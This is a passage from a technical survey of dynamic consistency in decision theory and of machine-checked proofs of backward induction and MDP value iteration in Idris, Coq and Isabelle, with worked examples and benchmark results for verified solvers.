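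For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, we can build a tree in which the agent chooses between $p$ and $q$ with probability $\alpha$ and gets $r$ otherwise. When the agent reaches the choice, it ignores the lost chance of $r$, so $p$ is acceptable exactly when $p \succsim q$. By dynamic consistency, planning to take $p$ must be acceptable in exactly the same cases. By reduction, the plans to take $p$ and to take $q$ are the lotteries $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ and $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$. So the agent must rank these mixtures the same way as $p$ and $q$, which is the independence axiom.

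Hammond's 2022 paper replaces these assumptions with one condition, prerationality. An agent is prerational if a single rule for choosing from sets of lotteries picks, in every finite tree and each of its subtrees, exactly those available lotteries that the agent's behaviour can lead to. The condition applies to the agent's actual moves, which can't conflict with themselves, and doesn't require its plans to be consistent. But the results of those moves must satisfy the same rule when judged from the start, and an agent with Allais preferences fails this requirement.

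The condition also rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent prefers $p$ to $q$, $q$ to $r$ and $r$ to $p$. The rule must pick something from all three, say $p$. Now suppose the agent can either take $q$ at once or choose later between $p$ and $r$. The same three lotteries are available, so its behaviour must be able to lead to $p$. To reach $p$, it must choose $p$ over $r$ at the later node, which contradicts its preference for $r$. The same argument works if the rule picks $q$ or $r$.

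Completeness is easier to derive, because the rule always has to choose something and Hammond defines preferences by the choices between pairs. An agent that can't compare a job in Paris with one in Rome, and would accept either, counts as indifferent between them. Transitivity then requires that a small pay rise in Paris would make the agent prefer that job, but many people with incomparable values would deny that it would.

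Hammond proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. Deriving expected utility from these conditions requires further assumptions, including continuity.

Requiring the rule to work in every finite tree is a strong demand, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole tree, which a chess player can't. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) extends this line of work to truncated trees, in which the agent has to use its own estimates for the subtrees it hasn't explored, and to "enlivened" trees. Hammond describes these as trees that can have consequences the agent couldn't have predicted, because they weren't in its original model.

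### Machina, McClennen and the cost of remembering

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Mark Machina (1989) argues that an agent that has borne a risk can reasonably let it affect later choices, even if the risk came to nothing. When choosing between $p$ and $q$, such an agent still compares the full mixtures with $r$. In problem A it compares 1 with 0.9901 and takes the million. In problem B it compares 0.0121 with 0.02 and gambles. The agent therefore carries out its plan in both problems, even though its preferences violate independence.

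Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Suppose the coin favours Abigail. If the toss no longer mattered to her preferences, the mother would again prefer tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and she would never stop tossing.

A defender of Hammond can reply that getting a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one. If outcomes are histories, the mother may well be maximising expected utility. But one can defend the Allais preferences in the same way, by treating "nothing, after a near-certain million" as worse than plain "nothing". If an outcome may include whatever the agent cares about, independence rules out very little.

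Machina's agent also has to remember what it would have received if chance had gone differently, because the right action depends on it. Its history can be the same in problems A and B up to the moment of choice, since all that has happened is that an 11% chance came up. A policy that maps histories to actions is therefore not enough unless it also takes the decision tree as an input. Bowling and colleagues object to constraints on averages for much the same reason.

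In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends the resolute chooser. He describes dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice" (quoted in Giang 2012, *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*), and an agent can achieve it by fitting the choice to the plan. Machina's agent prefers the million at the later node of problem A. McClennen's agent might prefer the gamble if it faced that choice with no history, but it treats having adopted the plan as a reason to follow it. Both agents make the same moves in this tree, so a theorem about behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

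The agent can also give up reduction. Suppose that in problem A it replaces the later choice with its value of 1.65, then applies its formula to the first stage, an 11% chance of 1.65 and an 89% chance of 1. The result is 1 + 0.11² · 0.65, or about 1.008, so the agent plans to gamble and then does. It is consistent within the tree, but it values the same final probabilities at 0.9901 when they come in a single stage.

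### A framework for sequential problems in Idris

Backward induction starts at the last decision, finds the best action in each state, assigns each state a value, then moves back one step and repeats. A sophisticated chooser reasons this way. Whether this method also finds the plan that looks best from the start depends on how the agent evaluates uncertainty.

Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*, wrote a general version of backward induction with a machine-checked proof. They used Idris, a programming language with dependent types, which means that a type can depend on a value. A proposition can then be a type and its proof a program of that type, so the type checker doubles as a proof checker. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2017), in *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*, generalised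 the rewards and removed the unproved postulates of the earlier theory. Slightly simplified, a problem in their framework consists of:

```
State  : (t : ℕ) → Type
Ctrl   : (t : ℕ) → State t → Type
next   : (t : ℕ) → (x : State t) → Ctrl t x → M (State (t+1))
reward : (t : ℕ) → (x : State t) → Ctrl t x → State (t+1) → Val
meas   : M Val → Val
```

`State t` is the type of possible states at step `t`, and `Ctrl t x` is the type of actions ("controls") available in state `x`. A policy for step `t` has the type `(x : State t) → Ctrl t x`, so a policy that picks an unavailable action doesn't compile. `PolicySeq t n` is the type of lists of `n` policies, one per step, starting at step `t`.

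`M` describes the kind of uncertainty. Depending on `M`, a value of type `M A` can be a single element of `A`, a list of possible elements, or a probability distribution over `A`. `M` has to be a monad, which means roughly that it can represent certainty and can flatten uncertainty about uncertainty into one layer. For probabilities, flattening is the reduction of compound lotteries. The measure `meas`, written $\rho$ in the formulas below, turns an uncertain value into a single one, such as the average or the worst case.

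The value of an empty policy sequence is zero. For a sequence that starts with policy $p$ and continues with $ps$, the value is

$$\mathrm{val}(p{::}ps,\,x) = \rho_{x'}\big[\,r(x') + \mathrm{val}(ps,\,x')\,\big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the possible next states and $r(x')$ is the reward for getting there. A sequence is optimal if no other sequence of the same length has a higher value from any state.

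The proof that backward induction finds an optimal sequence rests on Bellman's principle: if $ps$ is optimal and $p$ is the best first policy to put in front of it, then $p{::}ps$ is optimal. For any competitor $p'{::}ps'$,

$$\mathrm{val}(p'{::}ps') \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(p'{::}ps) \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(p{::}ps).$$

If raising the possible values never lowers the measure, the left inequality holds because $ps$ is at least as good as $ps'$ from every state. The right inequality holds because $p$ is the best first policy for $ps$. Induction on the number of steps completes the proof.

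To satisfy the type checker, Botta and colleagues also had to deal with dead ends, which people often skip in informal proofs. In one of their examples, the agent moves through five columns and can shift by at most one column per step, but at step 3 only the rightmost column exists. An agent that starts in the second column has to move right every time, and one that starts in the first can't reach the rightmost column in time. They call a state viable for $n$ steps if the agent can choose actions that let it continue for $n$ steps whatever happens. In the full framework, a policy returns an action together with a proof that every possible next state is viable for the remaining steps, the same guarantee needed for a robot that must not run out of battery.

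Finding the best action in each state is the user's job in general. The library includes a ready-made method for finitely many actions.

### Is it the right value?

At a 2019 introduction to this work, Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the value function, val, computes what people want to maximise. Val applies the measure at every step, as the algorithm does, so it is not an independent standard. An independent standard, val′, would list every possible trajectory, add up the rewards along each one, and apply the measure once at the end. In *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, Brede and Botta (2020) found that val and val′ can differ.

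Their example is a toy climate problem. The world is in a good or bad state, and emissions are low or high. Low emissions keep a good world good and may rescue a bad one, while high emissions keep a bad world bad and may ruin a good one. Ending a step in the good state earns 3 with low emissions and 2 with high ones, and ending it in the bad state earns 1 with low emissions and 0 with high ones. If the world starts out good and the policies are high, low, high, the possible totals are 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. With the sum as the measure, val′, which applies the measure once to all five totals, is 21, but val, which applies it step by step, is 13. Nobody would choose the sum as a measure, but the plain average also fails, since it makes val′ 4.2 and val 4.25.

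The Allais agent shows that the difference can change the decision. If its values of 0, 1 and 2 are the rewards and its formula with squared probabilities is the measure, raising the possible values never lowers the measure. The 2017 theorem therefore applies, and backward induction provably returns the gamble in problem A. The sure million is worth 1 by both val and val′, but gambling is worth about 1.008 by val and 0.9901 by val′. The theorem is correct, but its definition of "optimal" isn't the one the agent would use at the start.

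Brede and Botta give three conditions on the measure that make val and val′ equal:

- Unit: the measure of a value that is certain is that value.
- Join: flattening two layers of uncertainty and then measuring gives the same result as measuring each inner layer and then measuring the results.
- Addition: adding a fixed reward $v$ to every possible value adds $v$ to the measure.

The proof goes by induction on the number of policies. With none left, the total is certainly zero, and the unit condition gives the result. Otherwise, let $R(x')$ be the uncertain total of all the rewards after the agent reaches $x'$. Then

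$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{val}'(p{::}ps,\,x) &= \rho\big(\text{flatten}_{x'}\,[\,r(x') + R(x')\,]\big)\\
&= \rho_{x'}\big[\,\rho(r(x') + R(x'))\,\big] && \text{(join)}\\
&= \rho_{x'}\big[\,r(x') + \rho(R(x'))\,\big] && \text{(addition)}\\
&= \rho_{x'}\big[\,r(x') + \mathrm{val}(ps,\,x')\,\big] && \text{(induction)}
\end{aligned}$$

and the last line is the definition of val.

### Expected value, entropic risk and conditional value at risk

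Expected value meets all three conditions. The join condition is the rule that an average of conditional averages is the overall average. Giang identifies dynamic consistency with this rule and points out that without it, one could neither fold back a tree nor split a plan into parts. The addition condition holds because probabilities add to 1.

Entropic risk is a measure for cautious agents, with a parameter $\theta > 0$ that controls how cautious they are:

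$$\rho(X) = -\tfrac{1}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big].$$

For a fair coin toss between 0 and 2, with $\theta = 1$, this gives about 0.57, compared with a mean of 1. A guaranteed value $v$ gives $v$. Adding $v$ to $X$ multiplies the expectation of $e^{-\theta X}$ by $e^{-\theta v}$, which adds $v$ to the result. The join condition holds because $e^{-\theta\rho(X)}$ is the expectation of $e^{-\theta X}$, and expectations can be taken in stages. Entropic risk therefore meets the conditions, and backward induction is correct for it.

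Discounting changes this, because the framework lets users replace ordinary addition with $v + \gamma w$, where $w$ is the value of the future. The addition condition then requires $\rho(v + \gamma X) = v + \gamma\rho(X)$. In the coin example with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $v = 0$, the left side is about 0.38 and the right side about 0.28. The two differ because halving the stakes makes the agent less averse to the gamble, while the right side only halves the gamble's original value. The expected value still satisfies the condition.

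Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, up to some total probability. In this example, an agent uses CVaR over the worst half. A fair coin toss gives it 20 on tails, and on heads it chooses between a certain 3 and an equal chance of 2 or 10. Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the whole heads branch, so the plan to take 3 scores 3 and the plan to gamble scores 6. After heads, the worst half of the gamble is the 2, so the certain 3 scores higher. Backward induction therefore chooses the 3, which gives a plan that scores 3 before the toss when 6 was available. Like the Allais agent's measure, CVaR meets the unit and addition conditions but not the join condition.

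A known repair uses a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For the worst half, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(X) = \max_b\;\big(b - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\max(b - X,\,0)]\big).$$

For a fixed $b$, this is an expected utility of the total reward, so an agent can choose $b$ at the start, keep its running total in the state, and use ordinary backward induction. In the example, $b = 10$ gives the gambling plan its score of 6. After heads, with $b$ still at 10, the certain 3 scores −4 and the gamble scores 2. Keeping $b$ fixed therefore makes the agent carry on with its plan, as resolve does for McClennen's agent.

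| Measure | Unit | Join | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | Only without discounting |
| CVaR | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Allais agent's measure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst case of a list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain average of a list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum of a list | Yes | Yes | No |

Hurwicz's criterion, a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, is meant for agents that have no probabilities. Giang mentions earlier findings that it is dynamically inconsistent, and the join condition shows why. If one branch gives 0 and another gives 0 or 8, the criterion with equal weights gives 4 when one pools the outcomes but 2 when one evaluates each branch first.

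### How the conditions do the work of independence

The join condition contains all three assumptions of the argument for independence. It flattens the tree into one lottery, which is reduction. It also measures a branch on its own, which means ignoring past risks. Finally, it requires the two results to agree, which is a form of dynamic consistency.

To derive independence from the join condition, we treat the mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ as a two-stage lottery. By the condition, it has the same measure as a lottery that yields $\rho(p)$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\rho(r)$ otherwise. So $p$ affects the mixture's measure only through $\rho(p)$. If $\rho(p) \ge \rho(q)$, replacing $q$ with $p$ can't lower the measure of the mixture, which is half of the independence axiom.

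The other half needs the measure to be strictly increasing, meaning that raising any value with positive probability raises the result. The worst-case measure doesn't satisfy this. Suppose tails gives 0 and heads lets the agent choose between a certain 3 and a certain 2. Both plans have a worst case of 0 at the start, but 3 is better after heads. This agent fails Hammond's condition, because its rule accepts both plans at the start but only one after heads. Backward induction still picks a plan that is among the best from the start, the one that chooses 3. Correct backward induction is therefore a weaker requirement than prerationality.

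For probabilities, a theorem on generalised means by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, from around 1930, implies that any continuous, strictly increasing measure that meets the unit and join conditions has the form $f^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)])$ for some increasing function $f$. Ranking lotteries by this measure is the same as maximising the expected utility of the total, with $f$ as the utility function.

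The addition condition makes past rewards irrelevant to later choices. The agent from the previous section whose utility for $n$ parcels is $\sqrt{n}$ satisfies independence but not this condition. At first it prefers one certain parcel to a coin toss between three and none, but once it has delivered ten, it prefers the toss, since the average of $\sqrt{13}$ and $\sqrt{10}$ is about 3.38 and $\sqrt{11}$ is about 3.32. If the state leaves out the running total, backward induction with this agent's measure selects the certain parcel every time. Adding the condition leaves only linear and exponential functions $f$, so the only remaining measures are the expected value, entropic risk and its risk-seeking counterpart.

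An agent with some other utility can still use backward induction by treating the whole history as its state and receiving that history's utility as a single reward at the last step. The measure is then the plain expected value, which meets every condition. This is the most direct way to get from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to an optimal plan for a fixed number of steps.

### What the computer has checked

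Idris has checked the proofs that Bellman's principle holds, that backward induction is optimal as measured by val, that val and val′ are equal under the three conditions, and that backward induction is then also optimal as measured by val′. Brede and Botta also include machine-checked proofs that the conditions hold for the maximum of a list and for any list measure built from a suitable associative operation.

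They argue for the expected value on paper, from the laws of probability. Their sample code represents a distribution as a list of values and floating-point numbers, and they acknowledge that its type doesn't require the numbers to add up to 1. Botta and colleagues have a type for exact distributions, which contains a proof that the probabilities sum to 1. But their worked example about greenhouse gases uses a faster type with floating-point numbers, which only requires the sum to be positive. Rounding can break exact equalities such as the join condition, so the proof doesn't fully cover that program.

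In Idris, two functions that agree on every input aren't automatically equal, so Brede and Botta have to assume in their equality proof that applying either function to every element of an uncertain value gives the same result. This assumption would go unnoticed on paper. They prove it for lists, but anyone who uses another kind of uncertainty has to prove it for that kind.

Neither Hammond's theorem nor the calculations above for entropic risk and CVaR have been machine-checked. The step from a tree to independence would be easy to check by computer, since reduction is already a lemma in the Isabelle proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the work would be defining the set of all finite trees and consistent behavior across them.

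Brede and Botta leave open whether their conditions are necessary. When each state offers only one action, the conditions aren't needed, because the only policy is optimal under any measure. The remaining question is whether, for every measure that violates the conditions, there is some problem in which backward induction returns a suboptimal policy.

The framework also requires the number of steps to be fixed in advance. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where the number of moves has an upper limit but varies from game to game. A delivery robot that operates indefinitely is even harder to handle, because backward induction starts from the last step and the robot's problem has none.

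## Markov decision processes in Coq, Isabelle and Lean

Value iteration works even when a decision problem has no last step. It starts with any guess at the value function and repeatedly improves it by looking one step ahead. At least three projects have machine-checked proofs that this works, one in Coq and two in Isabelle. One of the Isabelle projects also produced solvers that run on standard benchmark problems.

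### A machine that breaks down

Suppose the owner of a machine makes one decision per step, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 1 | Working with probability 0.8, broken with probability 0.2 |
| Working | Rest | 0 | Working |
| Broken | Repair | −1 | Working |
| Broken | Wait | 0 | Broken |

Given an estimate $v$ of the values, the Bellman operator $T$ works out what each action is worth, which is its reward plus the discounted average of $v$ over the next states. It then keeps the best action's total for each state:

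$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big)$$

Here an estimate is a pair of numbers, $w$ for a working machine and $b$ for a broken one, so

$$T(w,b) = \big(\max(1 + 0.72w + 0.18b,\; 0.9w),\;\; \max(-1 + 0.9w,\; 0.9b)\big).$$

Value iteration applies $T$ over and over. Starting from zero, it gives:

| Round | Working | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0 |
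| 3 | 2.24 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 3.00 |
| 66 | 6.94 | 5.25 |

The values approach about 6.95 for a working machine and 5.25 for a broken one. We can find them exactly by assuming that the owner always runs a working machine and repairs a broken one. Then $b = -1 + 0.9w$ and $w = 1 + 0.72w + 0.18b$, which gives $w = 0.82/0.118$.

Each row of the table also gives the most the owner can expect when that many steps remain. With one or two steps left, a repair costs more than it brings in, so the owner should repair only when three or more remain. In the Coq library *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved this link between value iteration and backward induction for all finite MDPs. This part of the library lets the policy change from step to step, as it must here.

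### Why value iteration converges

Measure the distance between two estimates by the state where they differ most:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \max_s |u(s) - v(s)|$$

Call this distance $d$. The averages of $u$ and $v$ over an action's next states differ by at most $d$, so after discounting, the action's two totals differ by at most $\gamma d$. If two lists of numbers differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every entry, so do their maxima. Therefore

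$$\lVert Tu - Tv \rVert \le \gamma \lVert u - v \rVert,$$

which makes $T$ a contraction. For the machine, $T$ sends the guesses (0, 0) and (10, 10), which are 10 apart, to (1, 0) and (10, 9), which are 9 apart.

The rest is Banach's fixed-point theorem. If $Tu = u$ and $Tv = v$, the distance between $u$ and $v$ is at most γ times itself, so it is zero, and $T$ has at most one fixed point. To see that it has one, start from any $v_0$ and let $v_{n+1} = Tv_n$. Each move from one estimate to the next is at most γ times as long as the move before, so the moves have a finite total length and the estimates converge to some $v^*$. Since $T$ is continuous, $Tv^* = v^*$. Applying the contraction inequality $n$ times also bounds the error:

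$$\lVert v_n - v^* \rVert \le \gamma^n \lVert v_0 - v^* \rVert$$

In the example, $T$ turns values between 0 and 10 into values between 0 and 10, so the fixed point lies in that range. Starting from zero, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $10 \cdot 0.9^n$, and 66 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. (62 are actually enough.)

A program doesn't know $v^*$, so it has to decide when to stop by watching how much the estimates change. Stopping as soon as they change by less than 0.01 would be a mistake. For the machine this happens after 41 rounds, when the error is still 0.086. The correct relation follows from the contraction inequality and the triangle inequality:

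$$\lVert v_{n+1} - v^* \rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert v_{n+1} - v_n \rVert$$

With γ = 0.9, the error can be nine times the last change. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) therefore uses a stricter stopping rule from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The algorithm stops when the change is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ and returns the policy that looks best according to the final estimate. That estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimal values, and the policy's true values are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the estimate, so they are less than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal values.

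For the machine and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the rule stops after 68 rounds. The policy it returns, to run and repair, has looked best since round 2, but the rule cannot detect this. The theorem needs γ to be positive because the threshold divides by γ. Isabelle defines division by zero to be zero, so with γ = 0 the program would need a negative distance to stop and would run forever.

### From the fixed point to an optimal policy

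So far we know $v^*$ only as the fixed point of an operator. We still have to show that no policy has a higher value and that some policy attains $v^*$.

Let $T_\sigma$ be the Bellman operator for a fixed policy $\sigma$, which uses the action that $\sigma$ picks and takes no maximum. It is also a contraction, and its fixed point is the policy's value function $V_\sigma$. Picking the best action can't be worse than picking the action $\sigma$ picks, so

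$$V_\sigma = T_\sigma V_\sigma \le T V_\sigma.$$

Raising an estimate never lowers the output of $T$, so applying $T$ repeatedly gives $V_\sigma \le TV_\sigma \le T^2V_\sigma \le \cdots$. This sequence converges to $v^*$, so $V_\sigma \le v^*$.

The other half uses the policy that picks the best action in each state according to $v^*$. For the machine, this policy chooses running (worth 6.95) over resting (6.25), and repairing (5.25) over waiting (4.73). Since the policy attains the maximum in every state, $v^*$ is also a fixed point of the policy's own operator. That operator has only one fixed point, so the policy's value is $v^*$.

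Vajjha and colleagues turn the limit argument into a reusable rule called contraction coinduction: if $F$ is a contraction that preserves order, and $x \le F(x)$, then $x$ is at most the fixed point of $F$. The rule relies on a version of Banach's theorem that other researchers had already checked in Coq. With contraction coinduction, the proof that the greedy policy is optimal takes 15 lines of Coq, about as long as the same proof in English.

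Policy iteration is an alternative that finds an exactly optimal policy. It computes the value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best given that value, and repeats until nothing changes. If the owner starts by resting and waiting, both values are 0. Running then looks better than resting, but repairing still looks worse than waiting. Running and waiting gives values of 3.57 and 0, which make repairing worthwhile, and the next round changes nothing. The process must end because there are finitely many policies and none comes back once a better one has replaced it. Chevallier and Fleuriot checked in Isabelle that it terminates. They report that the CertRL paper also claims this result, but that they couldn't find the proof in its Coq files.

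### Lists, matrices and infinite histories

The three developments prove similar theorems from different foundations:

| | CertRL (Coq) | Chevallier and Fleuriot (Isabelle) | Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (Isabelle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Lists of weighted outcomes | Transition matrices | General probability spaces, with linear operators for values |
| Value of a policy | Sum of each step's expected reward | Sum of each step's expected reward | Expected total over infinite histories |
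| Policies compared, with no last step | Deterministic, based on the state | Deterministic, based on the state | Any, including random and history-dependent |
| Running solvers | No | No | Yes |

CertRL represents a distribution as a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1. These lists form the finitary Giry monad, the probabilistic case of the structure that the Idris framework uses for uncertainty. The monad's main operation draws from one distribution and uses the result to choose the next. If the owner runs the machine when it works and repairs it when it is broken, the machine works after one step with probability 0.8. Chaining two draws gives the probability that it works after two steps, 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.84.

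Squaring the transition matrix gives it too:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.16 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Vajjha and colleagues avoid matrices because they would have had to prove many tedious facts about them, for instance that the rows of a product still sum to 1. Chevallier and Fleuriot proved those facts. They argue that people in reinforcement learning know linear algebra and mostly don't know category theory, so a library based on matrices is more useful to them. Matrices also give a formula for the value of a policy with transition matrix $P$ and reward vector $r$, without an infinite sum:

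$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

Isabelle's standard vectors use the Euclidean norm, but the contraction proof measures the distance between two vectors by their largest coordinate difference. Isabelle allows only one norm per type, so Chevallier and Fleuriot represent value functions as bounded continuous functions, which have the norm the proof needs. They first had to give the set of states a topology in which every function is continuous, then redefine how matrices multiply these functions. The whole development has almost 7,500 lines.

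Chevallier and Fleuriot compute expected rewards with "slices". A slice is the set of states that the agent might be in at a given time, and a second function gives the probability of each state. For a machine that starts out working, the first three slices have probabilities (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.84, 0.16). The value is the sum of the slices' expected rewards, each multiplied by the appropriate power of γ. They derive the Bellman equation from this definition instead of assuming it.

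One of their design choices, adapted from earlier work by Johannes Hölzl, limits what a user can model. They represent an action only by the distribution over next states it produces. Suppose the owner could also polish a working machine for a reward of 0.1, and polishing always leaves it working. Polishing and resting then produce the same distribution, so they are the same action and can't have different rewards. This does little harm when finding the best policy, since one can drop the action with the lower reward. But a model of a learner that has to discover which action has the higher reward would need extra states to tell them apart.

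Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also build on Hölzl's libraries, but they define their own MDPs, with named actions, because agents in Hölzl's version can't choose at random. They use the general Giry monad, which covers both finite and continuous distributions. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Hölzl had checked in Isabelle, turns the rule for extending a history by one step into a probability distribution over infinite histories. The value of a policy is then the limit of its expected discounted reward over the first $n$ steps.

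The other two projects skip this construction and add up the expected reward of each step. Vajjha and colleagues consider the space of histories unnecessary, since people rarely make statements about all histories at once. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the two definitions agree, so a library can use either to compute values. The choice does affect preferences over histories, because the expected reward of each step doesn't determine how likely any particular history is. Only the third development has the objects that such preferences apply to.

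The Isabelle library is also the only one of the three that compares all policies when there is no last step. Consider a history-dependent policy in which the owner always runs a working machine, repairs it after the first breakdown, and leaves it broken after any later one. At step 3 the machine is broken for the first time with probability 0.128 and for the second time with probability 0.04. A policy that ignores the past can take each action in each state exactly as often at that step if it repairs a broken machine with probability 0.128/0.168, or about 76%. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that every history-dependent policy has a counterpart like this, with the same expected reward at every step. Together with the Bellman equation, this implies that in a finite MDP no policy, even one that remembers everything, beats the best fixed rule from states to actions. The theorem therefore also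 covers agents that learn, unlike the results in the other two libraries.

Because of this generality, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to prove that each infinite sum or integral was well defined before they could rearrange it, and Isabelle's automation often failed at that point. Their formalisation has about 13,000 lines.

None of these theories is vacuous. For example, Vajjha and colleagues built an MDP in Coq in which a turtle collects stars on a five-by-five grid, avoids red squares and moves opposite to the chosen direction a quarter of the time. Coq accepts it as an instance of their definition, so every theorem in the library applies to it.

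### Gaps in the textbook

Both Isabelle projects follow Puterman's book closely, and both found steps missing in it.

The first gap concerns the maximum in the Bellman operator. For each state, some policy achieves the highest value. Puterman's proof uses a single policy that does so in every state (or comes close, when there are infinitely many states), but the book doesn't prove that such a policy exists until later, and then only under extra assumptions. Chevallier and Fleuriot close the gap for finite MDPs by first proving that the policy exists. Their proof relies on the fact that a choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. For example, if the owner does best by running a working machine, they can still repair it when it breaks.

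Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found more problems in the treatment of Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses new values as soon as it has them. In round 2 of the example, it raises the value of a working machine to 1.72, then uses that number to give a broken machine 0.55. Ordinary value iteration reaches 0.55 only in round 3. Puterman tacitly assumes that one policy attains the maximum for this modified operator. This is less obvious than for the ordinary operator, because the new value of a later state depends on the actions chosen in earlier ones. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove it by going through the states in order. The book also gives no proof that the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. To prove this, they had to change the algorithm's last step so that it picks the policy with the Gauss–Seidel operator instead of the ordinary one.

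The gaps don't threaten any well-known result.

### Solvers that run

The mathematical algorithms use real numbers and abstract sets, which no computer can run directly. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz replaced these with concrete data structures step by step, proving each time that the result stayed the same, and had Isabelle generate code in Standard ML. They tested it on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The discount factor was 0.95 and the required accuracy 0.05. For comparison they ran PRISM, a widely used unverified tool that works with floating-point numbers. The table gives the number of problems solved:

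| Method | PRISM | Verified code, exact fractions | Same code, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Gauss–Seidel | 35 | 19 | 41 |
| Modified policy iteration | 35 | 27 | 42 |
| Policy iteration | 35 | 14 | 22 |

Modified policy iteration evaluates each policy only roughly before improving it. Full policy iteration does badly because it solves a system of equations exactly in every round, and the work grows with the cube of the number of states. (PRISM uses an approximation there.)

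The guarantee covers only the middle column. Exact fractions get longer with every round, which slows the computation. Gauss–Seidel slows the most because its fractions already grow within a round. The floating-point version is fast, but nobody has proved that its rounding errors stay small.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz get around this by computing the values quickly in floating point with an unverified Rust program, then passing them to the verified solver as its starting guess. The convergence theorem holds for any starting guess, so it doesn't matter how the program found them. Suppose it returns 6.95 and 5.25 for the machine. One exact round gives 6.949 and 5.255, a change of at most 0.005, so the new values are provably within 9 · 0.005 = 0.045 of the truth. If the Rust program had made a mistake, the change would be larger and the verified solver would keep iterating. This combination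 solved up to 40 of the 47 problems.

Users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the Standard ML compiler, and an unverified program that reads the problem from a file.

### Floating point with guaranteed bounds

Another way to get speed is to verify the floating-point program itself. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their program computes the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a target state, rather than a discounted reward.

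Without a discount factor, the Bellman operator needn't be a contraction, so a small change between rounds of value iteration no longer guarantees a small error. For example, if an agent reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Value iteration from zero gives 0.001 after one round, and a program that stops when the change is below 0.01 would return that value.

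Interval iteration applies the operator to two estimates, one that starts too low and one that starts too high, and stops when they are close. In this example the upper estimate stays at 1, and the lower one comes within 0.01 of it after about 4,600 rounds. The estimates can stay apart, however, if the agent can wait in a state forever. For example, if its only other option there is a gamble that reaches the target half the time and a dead end otherwise, the best probability is 0.5. But the upper estimate for that state starts at 1, and the option of waiting keeps it there. A preprocessing step has to merge or remove such loops first. Kohlen and colleagues proved in Isabelle that this preprocessing preserves the answer and that, with exact numbers, the two estimates then converge to the same value.

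The program rounds down in every operation on the lower estimate and rounds up in every operation on the upper one. The final theorem is about code for LLVM, a low-level language that compilers use, and guarantees that the true probability lies between the two results. It doesn't guarantee that the results are close, so a program that always returned 0 and 1 would also satisfy it, though a user would see the gap in the output.

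Kohlen and colleagues checked the gap experimentally on 49 benchmark cases, each with between 1 million and 100 million states. The estimates were always within one millionth of each other, and the verified code was about as fast as two unverified versions in the same tool.

The tool around it remains unverified, including the parser and the program that does the preprocessing, although the preprocessing method has a proof. A small piece of code that converts each probability from a fraction into a lower and an upper bound is also unverified. It first converts the numerator and denominator, which can have 64 bits, to floating-point numbers with 53 bits of precision, then divides with the correct rounding. If the numerator or denominator is very large, this conversion to floating point can round the wrong way unless the code guards against it.

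The same approach should work for discounted rewards and would be simpler, because a contraction has only one fixed point and needs no preprocessing. The proofs about rounding require non-negative numbers, so they don't cover a repair with a reward of −1. Adding 1 to every reward would fix this. When γ = 0.9, it would raise every policy's value by 10 and leave their order unchanged.

### Half a million states

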